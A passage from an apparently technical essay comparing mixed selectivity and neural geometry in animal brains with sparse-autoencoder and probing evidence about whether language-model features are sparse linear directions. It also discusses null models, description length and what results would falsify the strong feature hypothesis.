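This is the additive model with a constant and three atoms, one each for the stimulus, the context and their interaction. If the neurons' coefficients are random and independent, the three atoms' directions will be almost perpendicular. With 237 neurons, the typical cosine similarity between two directions is about 0.065. Every neuron can therefore have mixed selectivity even though each variable has its own direction. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the features of an artificial network has the same effect.

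Mixed selectivity also isn't evidence of superposition, even though superposition requires some mixed neurons, because three directions fit easily into 237 dimensions without overlapping.

The interaction term is harder to reconcile with the strong feature hypothesis. With V binary variables, there are $2^V-1$ variables and products of variables, and a code with maximal dimensionality gives each a direction. If each variable is always 1 or −1, all of these terms are nonzero on every trial. So the code satisfies the hypothesis's claims that features are one-dimensional and add together, but not its claim that they are sparse.

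### Few variables, all of them present

This dense mixing may reflect the experiments more than the brain. Every trial in Rigotti's data had a task, a first object and a second object. Tye and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks typically involve few variables, sometimes only one or two. The strong hypothesis concerns thousands or millions of features, nearly all of them absent at any moment. If two features are independent and each is present 1% of the time, both are present together only 0.01% of the time, so even their interaction is sparse. A brain could densely mix the few variables that matter for the current task and still represent everything else sparsely, and a recording with 24 conditions couldn't show whether it does.

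The brain can't completely mix every variable an animal might encounter, because that would take about $2^V$ neurons for V binary variables. Mixing 37 variables would take more neurons than the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Tye and colleagues propose that the brain mixes only the variables that belong together. If 20 variables divide into two tasks of ten, the requirement falls from about a million neurons to 2,048. They suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals, along with the wiring, determine which variables are mixed at a given time. If so, only a few variables would be in use at once, which is a kind of sparsity, though the variables within each group could still combine in every possible way.

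Mixing can also make individual stimuli harder to decode. Orhan and Ma (2015) studied theoretical populations in which each neuron's response to several stimuli is a mixture of its responses to each one alone. Some common forms of mixing harmed decoding more than a large increase in noise did, and the harm grew with the number of stimuli.

Two neurons are enough to see why. Suppose one outputs $x = 0.6a + 0.4b$ and the other $y = 0.4a + 0.6b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two stimuli. The difference between the stimuli is

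$$a - b = 5(x - y)$$

so decoding it multiplies the neurons' noise by five. If both neurons weighted the stimuli equally, the difference would be impossible to recover. Orhan and Ma found that the damage is smaller when neurons mix the stimuli in different ways. This makes their result weaker evidence against Rigotti's account, which relies on such diversity, and nonlinear mixing can even protect information from noise. But it does give a brain that needs the individual variables a reason not to mix them indiscriminately.

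### Generalising to new conditions

Another way to single out features is to test whether a readout works in conditions it wasn't trained on. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call a variable abstract if its readout passes this test. For example, they might train a decoder to recognise the context using only rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. If each condition has a random position in activation space, the decoder will perform at chance, even though one trained on all the conditions would do well.

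High dimensionality usually makes this kind of generalisation worse, but a code can be high-dimensional and still generalise. If the interaction between S and C is weak, every grouping is readable and S still has nearly the same direction in both contexts. Similarly, a language-model probe can generalise despite a faint XOR direction.

Bernardi and colleagues found a compromise of this kind in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action and the reward depended on which of two contexts the monkeys were in, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After seeing that the rule for one image had changed, the monkeys did better than chance on the others, so they had learned that the rules change together.

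The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. There are 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two groups of four. Most of these splits were decodable in every area before an image appeared, with average accuracy of 70% to 75%, but very few were abstract. These included the context and the reward value of the previous trial in all three areas, and the previous action in the prefrontal areas. A code that only added these variables together could match the generalisation, but not the number of decodable splits.

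A few variables were privileged, which supports the weak hypothesis. Tests of generalisation identified these variables, which ordinary decoding couldn't do. The set of privileged variables also changed over time. Shortly after the image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but it no longer generalised above chance.

The link between the abstract format and behaviour is less certain. On error trials, generalisation for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the area. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points on average, but the uncertainty was much larger and the drop was not statistically significant. In the prefrontal areas, the two drops were about the same size, so these data don't show that errors affect only the abstract format.

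### Mixing early and specialising later

Rigotti and colleagues and Bernardi and colleagues recorded from trained animals. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, began recording in the first session in which two monkeys encountered a task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, and they showed that they were learning by increasingly looking away on trials that wouldn't bring a reward.

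Early on, colour, shape and XOR could all be decoded from the 376 recorded neurons, whose selectivities were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Over about five weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the width of the shape, which never mattered to the task. XOR remained as decodable as before. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 even splits of the eight conditions also fell, and more of the neurons responded mainly to XOR.

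A preference for XOR could simply reflect the monkeys' expectation of a reward. To check, Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. They looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet predict the reward. At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish the new colours in the same way (the correlation was −0.15). After learning, the correlation rose to 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

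These findings suggest that dense mixing may be a stage of learning. An animal new to a task doesn't know which combinations matter, so it helps to have all of them readable, and later it can keep only the useful ones. The monkeys kept XOR, which the task required, while colour and shape faded. In the language-model experiments, by contrast, XOR looked like an accidental by-product.

Wójcik and colleagues leave open whether practice always simplifies the code. They think earlier studies may have found higher dimensionality because of how the animals were trained, or because the same information was relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others. They also suggest that the prefrontal cortex might keep a high-dimensional code when an animal has to switch between several conflicting tasks. Their evidence comes mainly from two monkeys and one rule. Because they moved the electrodes between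 sessions, they compared different neurons at each stage instead of following the same ones.

### Specialised and unspecialised neurons

Researchers also disagree about whether mixed-selectivity neurons fall into distinct groups. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish categorical populations, where neurons form groups with similar responses, from category-free ones, where each neuron responds to its own mixture of variables. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found categories in the frontal cortex of rats, with each group of neurons representing a particular variable in a decision. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports both purely selective and mixed neurons in monkeys that compared numbers. The activity representing the decision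 occupied few dimensions and generalised to new pairs of numbers.

Linear mixing is similarly disputed. A 2022 review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describes it as only marginally present in recordings. But *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) links linearly mixed neurons to codes that generalise across social situations.

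Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of variables. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron is linearly mixed if we treat these as two variables, but pure if the variable is praise in general. Dimensionality doesn't depend on how the variables are chosen, but it does depend on which conditions the experiment includes.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a 2024 preprint by Posani, Wang and colleagues, is the largest comparison so far and avoids some of these differences by using one species and one task. It covers more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Specialised neurons were mostly in primary sensory areas, such as the one for vision. Neurons elsewhere had far more diverse responses and rarely duplicated each other, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most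 Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, an announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The preprint also reports that linear separability was nearly maximal in every region. The version *Nature* published in 2026 replaces "always high-dimensional" in the title with "highly separable", which is closer to what the team measured.

This makes it unlikely that brains generally use one neuron per feature. The strong hypothesis is compatible with that, because its features are directions in activation space, which can involve many neurons. A population whose neurons fall into no distinct categories could still have a few directions that generalise, as the monkeys' prefrontal areas did.

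### From brains to artificial networks

Tye and colleagues consider mixed selectivity almost unavoidable in artificial networks, because each unit adds up many inputs and then applies a nonlinear function. They don't think the resulting code has to be very high-dimensional. When training sends every unit a detailed error signal, as backpropagation does, a network may learn only the combinations its task requires. Maximal dimensionality is most useful when the task a population will have to support isn't known in advance.

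Small simulations fit this account. Wójcik and colleagues trained networks on their XOR task with a penalty on total activity, and the units came to respond mainly to XOR. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. The network represented both properties in an abstract format, and many other groupings of the digits could still be decoded from its activity, much as in the recordings.

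Neither simulation resembles a language model, which learns by backpropagation but handles an enormous variety of tasks. On the account by Tye and colleagues, backpropagation's detailed error signal should push the model towards a few useful combinations, while the variety of tasks should push it towards keeping many combinations readable. The recordings don't show which pressure is stronger. Bernardi and colleagues' test is easier to apply to language models, because researchers can train a probe on some combinations of properties and test it on others, as Marks did by training a truth probe on Alice's statements and testing it on Bob's.

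## Which results would count against the strong hypothesis

Testing a readout on new combinations can identify one feature, but the strong hypothesis is about everything a network represents. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to decide in advance what would count as a failure.

### Testing one feature

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the inputs and the feature. Naming the feature means stating how to label an input $x$ with its correct value $y(x)$, how to measure errors with a loss ℓ, and what tolerance ε to allow. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs, the feature is linearly represented when some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

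$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This is a claim about decoding. A claim that the model uses the feature also specifies an intervention on the activation, and it holds if the intervention changes the model's output in the same way that changing the feature itself would.

If up to 1% of squares can be wrong, labelling OthelloGPT's board squares "mine, yours or empty" passes in the best layer (99.6% accuracy) and fails in the worst (90.9%). Labelling them "black, white or empty" fails in every layer. The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues mention a set of word embeddings that solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

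The definition averages over inputs, so it needs care with rare features. If a feature is present on one token in 10,000, a probe that always answers "absent" is wrong only 0.01% of the time and passes. The loss should give equal total weight to inputs with and without the feature. The definition also sets no tolerance for use, so researchers have to add one.

### Testing all features

Nobody has a list of a model's features, so we can't test them one by one. But we can test whether a dictionary accounts for everything that later layers use. For a given model, layer and distribution of inputs, the claim would be that some dictionary of $d$ atoms meets four conditions on new inputs:

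1. At most $k$ atoms are active at once.
2. The reconstruction error is at most a fraction δ of the variance.
3. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by at most η.
4. Changing the atoms' values changes later layers and the output as the proposed account predicts, within a stated tolerance.

The third condition limits how much the part of a vector that the features don't reconstruct can affect the model's output. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect, since 6% to 7% of a vector's variance can account for most of the effect on the answer. The average loss can also stay low when the reconstruction fails on rare inputs, so the test should include tasks that depend on rare knowledge.

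The claim is that such a dictionary exists, so failing to find one doesn't refute it. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so they would fail a test that allowed at most 300 active atoms and 10% error. But a better training method might produce one that passes.

A fair test therefore needs a positive control, a case where the right answer is known. Shi and colleagues describe a generator of artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies, correlations and frequencies like those of words. If a training method left 5% error on data like this and 30% on a real model's activations, poor training alone would be a less convincing explanation for the larger error.

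### Null models

A null model is a comparison case that lacks the structure we are looking for. If it scores as well as the case we are studying, the score isn't evidence of that structure.

| Null model | What it lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with matched statistics | Any structure beyond those statistics | The scale and spread of the activations |
| A transformer with random weights | Everything learned in training | The text and the architecture |
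| A dictionary with random atoms | Learned directions | The trained transformer and a trained encoder |

Lee and colleagues point out that rejecting the null hypothesis that activations follow a normal distribution does not show that they are linear.

In an informal experiment, Heimersheim compared SAEs with clustering. He sorted activations from two layers of Pythia-70M into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's average, which is roughly what an SAE with one active latent does. The averages explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, while better SAEs often exceeded 90%. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that activations are combinations of several features.

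Heimersheim also tried random data and tentatively found that the clusters explained 70% to 85% of the variance, but he warned that he hadn't checked the code. If random vectors were spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters could explain only about 4% of their variance. So the result is plausible only if the random data varied mainly along a few directions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a more careful comparison with matched random data, using activations built from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and normally distributed vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. For the same explained variance, SAEs could describe the first kind much more sparsely. The gap was smaller for real word embeddings, and it shrank when the artificial data first passed through a small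 untrained network. SAEs can thus detect sparse structure, but an untrained network can make structureless data look sparse too.

### Transformers with random weights

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent and used that explanation to judge which tokens activated the latent.

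In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but in the smallest models, random weights scored lower. When the researchers instead gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

The latents themselves were quite different in the two models. With random weights, most responded to one or a few tokens. One was active on "Stark", whether the text mentioned Tony Stark or the town of Starkville. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents were still easy to explain.

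Explanation scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, because a latent that detects one word is easy to explain. Some other tests do better. For a transformer trained on chess, Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 with random weights. Even this test needs a control for easy guesses, since a dictionary at an early layer scored 0.52 counting pieces still on their starting squares and 0.01 without them.

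### Dictionaries with random atoms

The third null model scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several common tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each atom a random direction and either fixed it or let it turn only slightly during training. The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

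| Minimum cosine similarity to the starting direction | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fixed) | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, with a limit of 0.8, the chance that any atom could turn far enough to match a given feature's direction exactly is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. However, an atom that has "barely moved" could still be partly aligned with a real feature. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

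Fixed atoms are the cleaner test. They detect concepts nearly as well as trained atoms, probably because a dictionary this large will contain some latents that match a concept by chance, but they are clearly worse for editing facts. Across three layers of two models, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

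Detecting concepts with one latent is very weak evidence for the dictionary's atoms, and successful editing is somewhat better evidence. None of these results counts against the strong hypothesis itself, because activations could be exact sparse sums even if a random dictionary scored well on an easy test.

A low score on one common measure of how well latents separate concepts is weak evidence against a dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which one dictionary contained 4,096 of the true directions in artificial data, with exactly the right values. It still ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on that measure.

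### Counting bits

Description length lets us compare the strong hypothesis with a specific rival. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. For $N$ activations, the average number of bits per activation is

$$\frac{L(\text{dictionary})}{N} + L(\text{active atoms}) + L(\text{error})$$

If $k$ of $d$ atoms are active and each value takes $B$ bits, describing the active atoms takes at most $k(B + \log_2 d)$ bits. Fewer active atoms shorten the description, but a larger dictionary increases the number of bits needed to identify each atom, which penalises a dictionary that memorises its data.

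Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of about 25,000 and 7 bits per value. It needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, but they got that figure by multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as in their formula, gives 2,006 bits.

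They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the other codes lose none. The difference is larger than it sounds. In the ideal case, sending a normally distributed number with a squared error of 7% of its variance takes

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

For 768 coordinates with equal variance, that is about 1,470 bits instead of 5,376. The SAE's message can also be about 300 bits shorter, because the order of the active atoms doesn't matter. The dictionary takes 134 million bits, but only 0.13 bits per activation if we use it for a billion activations. Since both codes now have the same error, we can leave out the bits needed to correct it.

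| Code, with 7% error | Bits per activation |
|---|---|
| SAE | 1,100 |
| All directions, equal variance | 1,470 |
| All directions, 90% of the variance in 100 of them | 570 |

The last row is hypothetical and assumes that the variance is spread evenly within each of the two groups of directions. A code can then use fewer bits by describing the 100 highest-variance directions precisely and the rest roughly. The SAE needs fewer bits than a code for structureless activations, but it could easily need more than a code that takes these differences in variance into account. We would need GPT-2's actual variances to know which needs fewer, so the original comparison doesn't show that GPT-2's activations are sparse sums.

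Minimising description length can also correct a fault of the sparsity penalty. In the example with three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common and each atom is either fully on or off. Naming a colour and a shape takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3$ bits, the same as naming one of nine objects. The dictionary with six atoms gives the shorter total description because it is smaller, whereas the sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary with nine. But if two features often occur together, an extra atom for the combination can shorten the code, whether or not the network uses a separate feature for it.

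In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The shortest code had atoms that looked like pen strokes. Denser codes used small fragments, and sparser ones used nearly whole digits.

A rival code that stayed shorter on new data would count against the strong hypothesis, especially if both codes had to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow error to be measured this way. The shorter code could still describe the activations well but the network's computation badly. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues are developing a framework that combines description length with faithfulness to the original computation (*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, 2026).

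### From weak to decisive failures

Supporters can defend the hypothesis against almost any single result, but some defences give up more of it than others. The table lists four kinds of failure, from weakest to strongest.

| Result | Cheapest defence | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A latent that nobody can interpret | Atoms don't have to be understandable. | None for the strong hypothesis, but a list of atoms may no longer tell us whether a model is safe. |
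| A linear probe that fails | The researcher tested the wrong feature. | Small if someone names the right one and an intervention confirms it. Otherwise "feature" just means "whatever is linear". |
| An error that persists as dictionaries grow | The dictionary is too small or badly trained, or the error is noise. | Without a limit on size, the claim becomes trivial. Calling the error noise implies that removing it is harmless. |
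| A structure that the network uses and no small set of atoms describes | It is a rare exception. | The hypothesis no longer covers all features, and its supporters have to say how many exceptions they allow. |

A failed linear probe is weak evidence against the strong hypothesis, partly because the network may not represent the property at all. In the chess study, linear probes fell short of a high standard of accuracy on 6 of 15 strategic concepts. Such a failure is stronger evidence if a nonlinear probe succeeds and an intervention shows that the network uses the property.

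Persistent error is more serious, and it doesn't look like pure noise. Shi and colleagues report that a linear regression on the activation predicted the squared size of an SAE's error with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Training could still be the cause, since rare features would make the same passages hard to reconstruct every time. The evidence against the hypothesis would be much stronger if several training methods left a similar error, all of them succeeded on realistic artificial data, and later layers used what the SAEs missed.

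To establish a decisive counterexample, researchers would have to identify a structure, show that changing it has the predicted effect, and show that descriptions of it in terms of atoms remain much longer or less accurate. The weekday circle doesn't meet the third requirement, because seven atoms describe it exactly. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer, but ten atoms describe it well, if somewhat clumsily.

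The onion code in small recurrent networks is the best candidate for a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. A supporter could describe "A in first place" and "A in second place" as two features that share a direction, but only by giving up the idea that each feature has its own. The code is a clear counterexample for those networks, though nobody has shown that large language models use a similar one.

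A claim that allows exceptions can still be tested. Suppose the claim is that at least 99% of a model's mechanisms work through atoms. If researchers picked 20 mechanisms at random and found three that didn't, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would happen only about once in a thousand times if the claim were true. However, it is hard to draw a random sample without using a method that can find only atoms.

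### False, or true but incomprehensible

One reader of Smith's essay suggested that existing techniques can't distinguish between two cases: the strong hypothesis is false, or it is true but involves features that people can't understand. This is often so in practice, because researchers judge dictionaries partly by whether the latents make sense to them.

The two possibilities do lead to different predictions, though, and we can test them without knowing what any atom means. If the hypothesis is true, we could record how the values of atoms 12 and 4,017 affect atom 88 in the next layer, and use such rules to accurately predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried. If the hypothesis is false, no reasonably small set of atoms and rules would predict what the network does.

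Incomprehensible atoms aren't necessarily harder to find. A top-k SAE found nearly all of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, although they were random directions with no meaning.

It is harder to tell whether the hypothesis is false or our methods just can't find the atoms. Smith suggested in 2024 that if a true set of features existed, something might change abruptly as dictionaries approached the right size, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Gradual improvement wouldn't show that the hypothesis is false, because dictionaries would also improve gradually on a model with many rare features. A dictionary that met all four conditions would be strong evidence for the hypothesis in that layer, even if nobody understood its atoms. If every attempt failed, the positive controls would show how much of the failure was due to the training methods.
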